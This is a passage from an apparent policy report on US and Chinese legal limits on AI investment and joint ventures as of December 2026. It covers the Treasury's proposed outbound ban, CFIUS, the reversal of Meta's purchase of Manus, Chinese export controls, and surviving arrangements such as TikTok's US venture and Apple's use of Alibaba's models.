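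Some exceptions survive from the present rule, and the most important for developers covers publicly traded shares. An American developer could still buy shares of Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu on a stock exchange, unless a separate Treasury list barred trading in them. It would lose the exception if it got a board seat or other governance rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Investors could also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as passive partners, or more with a binding promise that the fund would not use their money for a banned deal. Another exception allows a buyout of all the Chinese holders of a company, which could help where the company has moved out of China. A new exception for deals under $50,000 applies only to investments that require notice, which would no longer include any AI investments.

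The Treasury could force an investor to sell and impose a fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. For a $500 million joint venture, the maximum fine would be $1 billion. National Law Review notes that the draft drops criminal penalties, while export violations can still bring up to 20 years in prison. For the first time, investors could ask the Treasury whether a deal was likely to be illegal, but only after putting the main terms into a binding document. The Treasury could decline to answer, and any answer it gave would not be binding on it.

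Under the Treasury's text, Part 850, the current outbound investment rule, would govern everything investors did from 2 January 2025 until a new Part 851 took effect, and Part 851 would govern everything afterwards. Part 851 would therefore replace Part 850 for new joint ventures, but an investor who broke the old rule in 2026 could still face a penalty under it. Law firms describe this arrangement in two ways, both right in a sense. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) says Part 851 would replace the current rules, while another article in the National Law Review (2026) says it would "live alongside" Part 850.

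None of this is law as of 5 December 2026. The public has until 7 December to comment, and the Act requires final regulations within 450 days of its passage, by 13 March 2027. The Treasury could still narrow the ban, since the Act does not require a total ban and lets the department set technical thresholds for AI. The department says it "particularly welcomes feedback" on its approach.

In 2024, the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it. It thought such a rule would cost the US economy much more than a narrower one, and that it could identify dangerous systems without covering purely commercial ones. It now says that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" is sufficient to distinguish advanced models, and that uses have become harder to separate. DeepSeek's V3 shows why someone might think so. But even if 10²⁵ is a bad threshold, that alone doesn't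 justify banning investment in a company that makes an AI tutor for schoolchildren. The Treasury could have lowered the threshold or kept the notice requirement for weaker systems, and companies that comment will probably say so.

The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026 do not appear to have loosened any of these rules. The Treasury published the proposal a month after the presidents agreed to hold an AI dialogue, even though Bessent is in charge of both. Holland & Knight's analysis of 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen summit, describes the October version of the ban as still open for comment. Bessent might hold back the final version to use in bargaining, since the trade truce runs out two months before the final rule is due, but this is speculation and developers can't plan a joint venture around it.

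### Chinese money in an American developer

A cross-shareholding also requires the Chinese developer to own part of the American one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such purchases for security risks. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. Under the Treasury Department's *Covered control transaction* (2020), CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, including one "carried out through a joint venture".

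Whether CFIUS could review the Singapore venture depends on what the partners put into it. In the Treasury Department's examples, a branch located entirely outside the United States is not a US business, and a foreign company that starts an operation from scratch is generally not taking over an existing one. If the American developer moved an existing San Francisco laboratory into the venture, with its staff, contracts and technology, the Chinese partner's half could well give it control of a US business. A shell company would not help to hide the owner, because CFIUS treats even a company incorporated in the United States as foreign if foreign nationals control it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm.

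CFIUS can also review a stake too small to give control, if the American company works with certain critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI developer probably falls into at least one of these groups. The deal would then come under review if the investor got a board or observer seat, access to technical information that is not public, or a say in decisions about the technology beyond voting ordinary shares. A Chinese developer that bought 5% of an American one and got none of these might avoid review, but it would still be investing against the US government's stated wishes. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict investment in American technology by people and companies affiliated with China.

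The rules in both directions therefore leave the most room for small, passive stakes that come with no inside information. The race model in the previous section also favours such stakes, but even two 10% stakes did little to reduce the danger there. US regulators would probably object to a Chinese holding several times larger.

The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) also limits what the partners could do with personal data, including health and financial records, precise locations, genetic data, and biometric identifiers such as voice prints. It applies when Chinese companies, or people living mainly in China, would get access to such data in bulk. The thresholds are low by the AI industry's standards: 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers and 10,000 for health records, counting everything shared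 over the previous 12 months. Companies may not sell such data to Chinese buyers. They may give access through employment, supplier or investment agreements only if they follow federal security requirements, and they may not give access to genetic data even then.

Real conversations between users and a model are useful to a safety team because they reveal failures that testers never think of. But users also tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. An American developer with millions of users would quickly pass the 10,000-person threshold, so it would have to remove the personal details or keep its partner's engineers away from the logs. Sharing the model can also cause a problem if it can reproduce personal data from its training. The simplest solution is to use invented conversations, as many researchers already do, and accept that they are less realistic.

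### Security and self-reliance

The official case for restricting investment rests less on money than on the other benefits an American investor can bring to a start-up, which the Treasury listed in 2024 as reputation, managerial help, contacts and access to markets. The Treasury argued that the Chinese government can direct companies to acquire technology and compel them to share it with the armed forces, so helping a civilian firm may end up helping the military. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), which reprints the department's announcement, adds surveillance and human rights abuses to these concerns. Supporters also see the rules as a response to Chinese policies that press foreign companies to hand over technology, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Opponents quoted in the same report think sanctions and export controls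 can deal with the risks without abandoning America's traditional openness to investment.

This argument applies quite well to joint ventures, where engineers can pass on know-how even if everyone keeps to the agreed subject. It applies poorly to small holdings of listed shares, so the rules mostly don't restrict them.

The main argument against the rules is that they push China to become self-reliant. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2025 that the chip controls had failed and had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from selling more chips to China, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese data centre that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing a better chip. But Beijing adopted its plan to make more of its own advanced technology in 2015, seven years before the broad controls on AI chips, so it would probably have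 pursued self-reliance anyway, if more slowly.

China also needs foreign chips more than foreign money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. MERICS likewise found that the Chinese industry ran mostly on domestic capital. Chip controls therefore slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage a rival chip industry. An investment ban has less of both effects. The Treasury conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace American investors.

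If the ban would neither slow China much nor push it much further towards self-reliance, its other effects deserve more attention. The Treasury would stop getting notices about AI deals, which it has valued for showing where American money goes. Chinese officials who suspect that "safety" means containment would also have a new example, since the ban makes no exception for a venture that studies only safety. The strongest argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an exception for safety work would be easy to abuse. Two companies could call almost any research on making models more reliable "alignment", and a regulator would struggle to prove them wrong.

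American companies that use Chinese models may soon have to disclose this on their websites. Holland & Knight cites a Reuters report from November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed such a requirement. Using the models would remain legal, though some companies might stop to avoid embarrassment.

The table applies only US law to the forms of partnership set out at the start. It assumes the Chinese partner is not on a US restricted list and does no military work. "Restricted" means the partners must notify the government, get a licence, accept a review or stay within set limits.

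| Form | Under the rules of December 2026 | If the Treasury adopts its proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Joint research under contract | Restricted: controlled technology needs a licence, and personal data has limits | Restricted; banned if it amounts to a joint venture that develops any AI system |
| Licensing an American model to a Chinese developer | Restricted: Commerce can demand an export licence by letter | Restricted |
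| Licensing a Chinese model to an American developer | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with disclosure under a separate rule |
| American minority stake in a Chinese developer | Allowed for publicly traded shares without special rights; for private stakes, restricted above 10²³ operations and banned above 10²⁵ | Allowed for publicly traded shares without special rights; otherwise banned, apart from small fund investments |
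| Chinese minority stake in an American developer | Restricted: CFIUS can review it unless it is small and passive | Restricted |
| Cross-shareholding | Restricted, and banned if the American side's holding is | Banned unless the American side holds only publicly traded shares without special rights |
| Joint venture that trains AI models | Investment allowed for small civilian models, restricted above 10²³ operations, banned above 10²⁵; export controls apply throughout | Banned |
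| American purchase of a Chinese developer | Restricted above 10²³ operations, banned above 10²⁵ | Banned, apart from some complete buyouts |
| Chinese purchase of an American developer | Restricted: CFIUS would review it and the president could block it | Restricted |

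## Chinese controls and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

A joint venture that complied with every American rule would still have to satisfy the Chinese government, which can block foreign purchases, stop technology and data from leaving the country, and put pressure on the people involved. The best-known case is Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. Chinese officials barred two of its founders from leaving China and, four months after the sale, ordered Meta to give up the company.

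### From Wuhan to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in Wuhan and Beijing in 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that put several AI models in one window, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). In March 2025 it released Manus, an AI agent that can research a market or write software with little supervision. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, the law firm O'Melveny writes in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). But Manus relied on existing Western language models, and its own contribution was the software that directs them, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026).

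In April 2025 Manus raised $75 million from the American venture capital firm Benchmark. The investment prompted a US Treasury inquiry, presumably under the outbound investment rule, according to *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and wound down its Chinese operations. Enough Chinese technology firms have made this move that it has a nickname, "Singapore-washing". It can help with both the US and Chinese governments, because American investors and foreign buyers can argue that the company is not Chinese.

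Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and the sale closed that month. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving the country.

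On 27 April, the NDRC issued a one-sentence order that prohibited a foreign acquisition of Manus and required everyone involved to withdraw from it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta, and that Meta responded that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". Another law firm's analysis, Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's investment security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

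### Why the security review could undo the sale

The review operates under measures that took effect in 2021. The NDRC and the commerce ministry jointly lead the office that runs it, which is based at the NDRC. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) compares the review to CFIUS, since both can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. Foreign investors must file before gaining control of a Chinese business in certain sectors, including "key technologies" and important internet products.

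China defines control broadly. A foreign investor has control if it holds more than half the shares, if a smaller holding gives it enough votes to sway the board, or if it can otherwise materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. An American developer with 15% of a Chinese developer and a say in its research plans might therefore count as controlling it. Chinese officials can also review purchases of shares on a stock exchange if they affect national security, even when the American exception for listed shares covers them.

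Nobody appears to have filed the Manus deal for review, but the office can call in unfiled deals. Officials also considered other tools with narrower scope.

| Tool | What it governs | Could it reverse a completed purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Investment security review | Foreign investment that may affect national security | Yes |
| Technology export controls | Transfers of listed technology abroad | No |
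| Data-transfer rules | Personal and other sensitive data leaving China | No |
| Merger control | Deals that harm competition | Perhaps, after a long review with evidence and published reasons |

O'Melveny points out that the export and data rules do not govern who owns a business. Officials could have used them to keep Manus's code or Chinese user records from Meta, but Meta would still have owned the company and employed its engineers. Competition law would have required the regulator to have evidence that the deal harmed competition and to publish its reasoning. The security review let officials act quickly without explaining their decision.

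The order refers to a "project" and does not name a company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the legal entity. That would make sense, because the legal entity was Singaporean and the measures cover foreign investment in China. If the order had named the Singapore company, Meta could have argued that no Chinese enterprise had changed hands.

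The word "project" may mean less than this, however. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" just means the deal, as it often does in Chinese official language. Another state outlet, CGTN (2026), describes the deal as foreign investment "into the Manus project". Either way, the office was claiming authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Zhou explains that Chinese regulators care less about where a holding company is based than about where its technology was developed and whether its staff and data are still tied to China.

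### Separating Manus from Meta

By April Meta had built Manus into its products, including its advertising systems, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Russian edition of Inc. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reports that the two companies had cut their operational and data links by 12 June. Manus said on 11 August that it would soon be independent again, and announced on 1 September that it was. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus also had to delete data that some users had created since the purchase. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions".

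Manus's current ownership is less clear. In June, some of its early investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). They included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, according to the Financial Times report, Tencent was seeking the largest stake, though not a majority, and Benchmark did not plan to take part.

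In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital, reportedly at a valuation of $4 billion, about double what Meta had offered. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested. Chinese investors therefore probably own most of Manus, but the company has not published its shareholdings or said how it and Meta divided their intellectual property, according to UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* (2026).

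Manus did not have to leave Singapore, where it still has more than 100 employees. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the authorities have lifted the founders' exit bans. But Manus has strengthened its ties to China. It is hiring in Beijing to build a product for the Chinese market, and Xiao has set up a new, wholly owned company there.

Meta's engineers had months to study Manus's software and talk to the people who wrote it, and returning the shares could not undo what they had learned. After the deal collapsed, Meta put more effort into its own agents and produced an app called Muse. Nobody has shown that Muse uses anything learned from Manus, but Beijing's order could not have prevented that. Beijing therefore acted too late if it mainly wanted to keep Manus's methods from an American rival.

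### What Beijing wanted

Officials gave no reasons, so analysts have offered several explanations. One is that officials were protecting strategic technology. Zhou thinks they saw advanced software developed largely in China, data connected to China and skilled engineers passing to a major American company. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that an AI company's founders and engineers are often part of its intellectual property, so a sale can transfer research capacity even if no files cross a border.

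The case also fits a pattern that Zhang (2026) describes in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, in which the Chinese government runs its technology sector much as a company runs a digital platform. In Zhang's account, the government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave.

Manus is a slightly odd company for China to protect in this way, since it depends on Western models. Chinese officials let it stay in Singapore after Meta's purchase was reversed, so they seem to have objected more to its American ownership than to its being based abroad.

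The ban on Meta's purchase of Manus may have been a response to US controls. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Associated Press that it "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China". It also came less than a month before President Trump's visit to Beijing, when a new bargaining chip would have been useful. But Chinese authorities have since stopped SoftBank, a Japanese company, from completing a $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss group ABB's robotics business because the sale included operations in China, and retaliation against Washington would not explain that decision.

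A third explanation is that Beijing wanted to warn founders against moving abroad to escape its rules. Wendy Chang of MERICS, quoted by China Money Network, sees the case as a signal that China will not tolerate such moves. This explanation best accounts for the exit bans, which applied to the founders personally. In March, according to RSIS, Beijing also warned the founders of AI firms against transferring talent, and another start-up, MicoMind, distanced itself from US businesses afterwards. The warning probably mattered more to Beijing than Manus's software did. Still, officials would be unlikely to have warned AI founders if they did not consider AI strategic, so the first and third explanations overlap considerably.

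The Chinese government says it remains open to lawful deals. He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, said in April that the government supports companies' cross-border operations and technological cooperation, provided they comply with Chinese law and follow the proper procedures. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China reviews foreign investment under its laws. State media say the decision was not aimed at any country or company. These statements leave room for partnerships, but they would reassure investors more if the government had said which rule Meta broke.

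### Technology, staff and data

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The bans would cover core technology for large models trained on the most sensitive national data and for agents that serve defence or core government work.

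Leading commercial models would mostly need licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or safety.

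No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had met the second test. The third test is vague because the draft does not say whose rankings count, and a developer could bring a model under the controls by making it unusually safe.

A licence would be needed for unpublished weights, source code, training methods and important checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Alignment researchers would want all of these. For example, if a finished model deceives its users, researchers can test earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour appeared.

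Publishing would be much easier, because the draft does not cover technology already public and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), running a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas servers might get an automatic licence. A venture half owned by an American developer might not qualify for one.

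The ministry says the controls would help prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. By July, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because they were worried about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). These reasons resemble those the US government gave for restricting Mythos in June. Both governments are citing AI's dangers to justify controls that would make joint research on those dangers harder.

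The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but an interim registration requirement applied immediately. Until the final catalogue takes effect, Chinese companies must register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or before they let a foreign entity become the technology's owner or actual controller. ChinaTalk says the requirement on changes of control "effectively codifies the Manus case". Under the final rules, a similar sale would need an export licence, so officials could stop it before the buyer saw the code.

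Another set of rules, in force since 1 June, governs Chinese investment abroad. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports that the authorities can review overseas investments for national security, and that companies may not pass on restricted technology by training foreigners or sending staff abroad. Joint ventures and cross-border research projects may need extra approvals. In the imagined Singapore venture, the Chinese developer's money and its 20 engineers could both need permission. James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it too early to say that foreign firms must rethink their Chinese partnerships.

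China's data-transfer rules would limit what those engineers could bring with them. The rules cover sensitive personal information and "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Zhou treats access from abroad as raising the same issues as a transfer, so keeping the data on a server in Beijing would not avoid the problem. Since American rules also restrict personal data, neither developer could easily show the other its users' real conversations.

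### American money and researchers' travel

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to refuse American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. The original report, *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), names Moonshot AI as one of the firms. AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* also names StepFun, another model developer, and says that regulators did not want ByteDance to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

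The evidence for this is decent but unofficial. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*. China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the matter, and the NDRC does not appear to have published any such rule. Several firms probably received the guidance, but its scope is unknown, so an American developer could not tell, for instance, whether it would apply to a Singapore fund that manages money for American pension schemes.

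Chinese developers have other sources of money. Zhang reports that in June a national AI fund, launched in 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), was close to investing in DeepSeek. Such an investment could make partnerships with Americans even harder, because the US Treasury's proposed investment ban would cover any company the Chinese government directs.

The evidence of travel restrictions is strong only for the two Manus founders. The Financial Times reported that they were under exit bans, and Lianhe Zaobao separately reported that the authorities had later lifted the bans. In March, Beijing warned AI founders about moving talent abroad, but the warning was not a travel ban. The government does not appear to have published a general rule on travel by AI researchers.

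Even occasional exit bans could disrupt a joint project. A Chinese engineer working in Singapore might fly home for the New Year and be barred from leaving China. The American partner could plan for one absence, but if relations worsened, the authorities might stop the whole Chinese team from leaving.

### A venture in a third country

Manus had difficulty satisfying both the US and Chinese governments because what reassured one tended to worry the other. Removing Chinese owners and closing Chinese operations made the company easier for Americans to buy, but Chinese officials saw this as an attempt to take Chinese technology out of their reach. Keeping a large team in Beijing might have reassured them, but it would have made the US Treasury more likely to treat Manus as Chinese. RSIS says Singapore offers such firms neutrality but does not insulate them from pressure.

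A joint venture would do better to build a new business than to take over an existing Chinese one. If two developers set up a company in Singapore, hired people there and wrote their own software, no Chinese company would change hands and the security review would have less to act on. If the Chinese developer instead moved an established team and its code to Singapore and gave the American developer half the votes, the venture would be much more like the Manus deal. Chinese rules on exports and overseas investment could apply in both cases.

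Singapore might also ask its own questions. Kam proposes that Southeast Asian governments check who really controls an AI firm, where its technology came from, how it obtains chips and where its data goes. A venture with one American and one Chinese owner would struggle to give simple answers.

Meta might have avoided some of this by filing with the NDRC before it bought Manus. O'Melveny suggests that future buyers of important Chinese technology consider doing so. The preliminary review takes up to 15 business days, the general review up to 30 and the special review up to 60, or about five months in all, and officials can extend the special review. Filing would also have meant conceding China's authority over a Singapore company, which Meta had an interest in denying.

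A buyer can be better off filing a deal for approval even if filing makes the deal less likely to survive. Suppose that a deal is worth $500 million to the buyer, that a refusal before closing would cost it $20 million, and that a forced reversal afterwards would cost it $300 million. If officials would leave an unfiled deal alone 70% of the time, not filing is worth 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 300, or $260 million on average. If they would approve a filed deal only 55% of the time, filing is worth 0.55 × 500 − 0.45 × 20, or $266 million.

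A filing probably wouldn't have saved Meta's deal, since the objections to an American owner would have been the same in December as in April. It could have prevented Manus's users from losing their data, and perhaps kept its founders from being banned from leaving the country. A research venture would have a better chance than a sale, because the office can approve a deal with conditions and the partners could offer more concessions, such as keeping the Chinese developer's source code in China and publishing the results.

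## Commercial arrangements that have gone ahead

Beijing undid Meta's purchase of a whole company, including its engineers and code, but both governments have tolerated some smaller arrangements, even while arguing over chips and distillation. The main ones are TikTok's US joint venture, Apple's use of Alibaba's AI in China, and American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Two older chip ventures between AMD and a Chinese partner also went ahead, until US controls restricted them.

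### TikTok's US joint venture

TikTok is a video app whose Chinese parent, ByteDance, also trains AI models. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of the American business or see the app banned. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over part of that business. According to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Other investors hold the remaining 35.1%. ByteDance is still the largest shareholder, but its stake is just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

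Americans hold most of the seven board seats at TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. The venture is responsible for US users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm, an AI system that picks the videos each person sees. Oracle hosts the data and the algorithm in the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC established in compliance with the Executive Order*.

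ByteDance kept the parts of TikTok's US business that earn money. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes a separate ByteDance-owned company that employs some of TikTok's US staff, and advertising and online shopping remain outside the joint venture. The shopping business accounted for about 2% of American online retail spending in July, according to etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026). Its US head reports to ByteDance's e-commerce chief, and six of its seven US category managers previously worked in China.

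It is less clear who owns the algorithm. Legis1 reports that ByteDance still owns the intellectual property and licenses it to the venture, but Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) found the January announcement unclear on this point. A licence would suit Beijing, which has restricted exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020. The venture is retraining the algorithm on American users' data, so its version may gradually diverge from ByteDance's.

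Both presidents approved the deal. The 2024 law forbids the US business to cooperate with ByteDance on running the algorithm, and a licence comes close to such cooperation. President Trump nevertheless declared the arrangement compliant in September 2025 and later thanked Xi Jinping for approving it. The deal could still end if Washington interpreted the law more strictly or if China blocked the licence, though in the second case the venture would still have a working copy of the algorithm.

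Outsiders can't easily check how separate the venture is from ByteDance. Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained to the venture in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards. In October a Politico investigation, summarised in MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), found that US employees still worked with ByteDance colleagues on new features and moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging software. It found no proof that the Chinese authorities had access to American users' data.

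### Apple and Alibaba

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on Apple's newer devices. In the United States it can pass difficult questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is not available in China. Apple therefore needed a Chinese partner, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba.

Approval took much longer. China's internet regulator registered Apple's service on 15 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* reports that the industry ministry then approved Alibaba's models. Developers have been testing the features since 4 November, and Apple plans to release them to the public in December with iOS 27.3. The arrangement does not appear to have needed approval from any US agency.

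In Apple Intelligence in China, Alibaba's Qwen model takes ChatGPT's place. Qazinform's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI to be integrated into Apple Intelligence in major partnership* reports that users choose whether to turn Qwen on, and that Alibaba has promised not to train its models on their requests or Qwen's replies. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) adds that phones sold in mainland China will download a content filter and keep it when their owners travel abroad, and that cloud requests will go to Chinese servers rather than Apple's own system. Apple controls the phone and decides when to offer Qwen, Alibaba controls the model, and Chinese regulators decide what either company may show.

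Apple and Alibaba may have done more than put Alibaba's Qwen on Apple's phones. In August, three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support. According to the Indian Express' copy of the report, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, this would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model in China. Neither company commented. The two companies jointly developed the model if Alibaba's engineers helped design the training, but Alibaba was a supplier if "support" meant only computing power and help with the regulator. The model is probably modest, since Apple still sends users to Qwen for broader questions.

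The Chinese authorities could end the arrangement by withdrawing the registration, and the US government could do so by imposing sanctions on Alibaba, one of the six firms that US agencies accused of distillation in September.

### Chinese models inside American companies

Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. The delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot AI's Kimi. Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought, built the model in its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, gives these examples and explains that Chinese open-weight models are attractive because they cost less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and perform well enough. A US government website has also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

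The four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month to mid-November were Chinese, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. This ranking probably overstates their importance to American business, because OpenRouter also has customers outside the US and large companies often buy directly from developers.

In this arrangement, only the model's weights have to cross the border. The American company can run the model on US servers, so the Chinese developer doesn't need to see any data. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. Neither government has approved these uses individually, and neither paid them much attention until 2026.

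Washington has since taken several steps against Chinese models without banning private companies from using them:

- In April the Republican leaders of two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere.
- The same month, House Republicans proposed a bill that could lead to sanctions on Chinese firms that distill American models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.
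- The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.
- In October the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.
- In November Reuters revealed the proposed disclosure requirement for companies that use Chinese models, though it was not clear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

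*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would not necessarily stop Americans from using a firm's published models, because the list restricts what people send to a firm, not what they download from it. Z.ai is on the list, and Americans can still download its models. Sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers, which the April bill also mentions, could go further. Companies might have to stop using the models, although existing copies would remain on American servers.

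### AMD's chip ventures

In 2016 AMD, an American chip designer, agreed to license a processor design to joint ventures with THATIC, a Chinese investment company linked to the supercomputer maker Sugon. AMD was to receive $293 million in fees, plus royalties. It owned 51% of one venture, which held the licensed technology, and 30% of the other, Hygon, which adapted the design and sold the chips. Hygon's first server processors closely resembled AMD's own, with changes such as Chinese encryption methods.

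AMD says that it briefed the Defense and Commerce departments before entering its two joint ventures with THATIC, that no agency objected, and that Commerce told it the technology was not restricted. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that some Pentagon officials had tried to stop the deal. In June of that year, Commerce put THATIC, Sugon and both joint ventures on the Entity List, citing the military uses of Sugon's computers, and AMD could no longer supply them with technology.

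The listing came too late to keep the design out of China, though the controls did stop AMD from helping further. Hygon continued to develop and sell processors, went public in Shanghai in 2022 and now also makes AI chips. AMD was still reporting royalty income from the venture in 2022.

### What the survivors have in common

| Arrangement | What crosses the border | Who has control | What governments approved | What could end it |
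|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's US venture | The algorithm, to the US; shopping and advertising income, to ByteDance | A mostly American board; ByteDance for shopping and advertising | Both presidents approved it | A stricter reading of US law, or a Chinese block on the licence |
| Apple and Alibaba | Apple's phones and software, to China; perhaps know-how in both directions | Apple for the phone, Alibaba for Qwen | Two Chinese regulators cleared it | Loss of Chinese registration, or US sanctions on Alibaba |
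| Chinese open-weight models in the US | Model weights, to the US | The American user | Neither approved particular uses | A US ban on their use; fewer Chinese releases would weaken it |
| AMD's chip ventures | Processor designs, to China; fees, to the US | AMD in one company, the Chinese partner in the other | US agencies let it proceed, by AMD's account | The Entity List stopped AMD's help in 2019 |

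The three arrangements that have gone ahead mainly involve products and licences. None is a joint effort to build one of the most advanced AI models, and only Apple's China model comes anywhere near joint development. All three systems run largely in the country where their users are, which makes it easier for that country's government to keep users' data there.

The arrangements that have survived also send little advanced American AI to China. TikTok's algorithm and the open weights go from China to the United States, and Qwen was already in China. AMD's arrangement, which sent chip designs from the United States to China, is the one that US controls cut off. Microsoft is an exception because it sells OpenAI's models in China, but its customers there get only the models' output, not the weights.

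Four cases can't show that governments object to joint development itself. The US Commerce Department acted against AMD's partners because of Sugon's military customers, and might have done the same if AMD had sold them finished chips. American and Chinese developers have also rarely proposed building an advanced model together, so nobody knows how the two governments would respond.

### Whether commercial ties build trust

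Commercial ties could build trust in two ways. A company that deals with a partner for years sees whether the partner keeps its word. The company also knows that the partner is less likely to cheat, because cheating would lose it future business.

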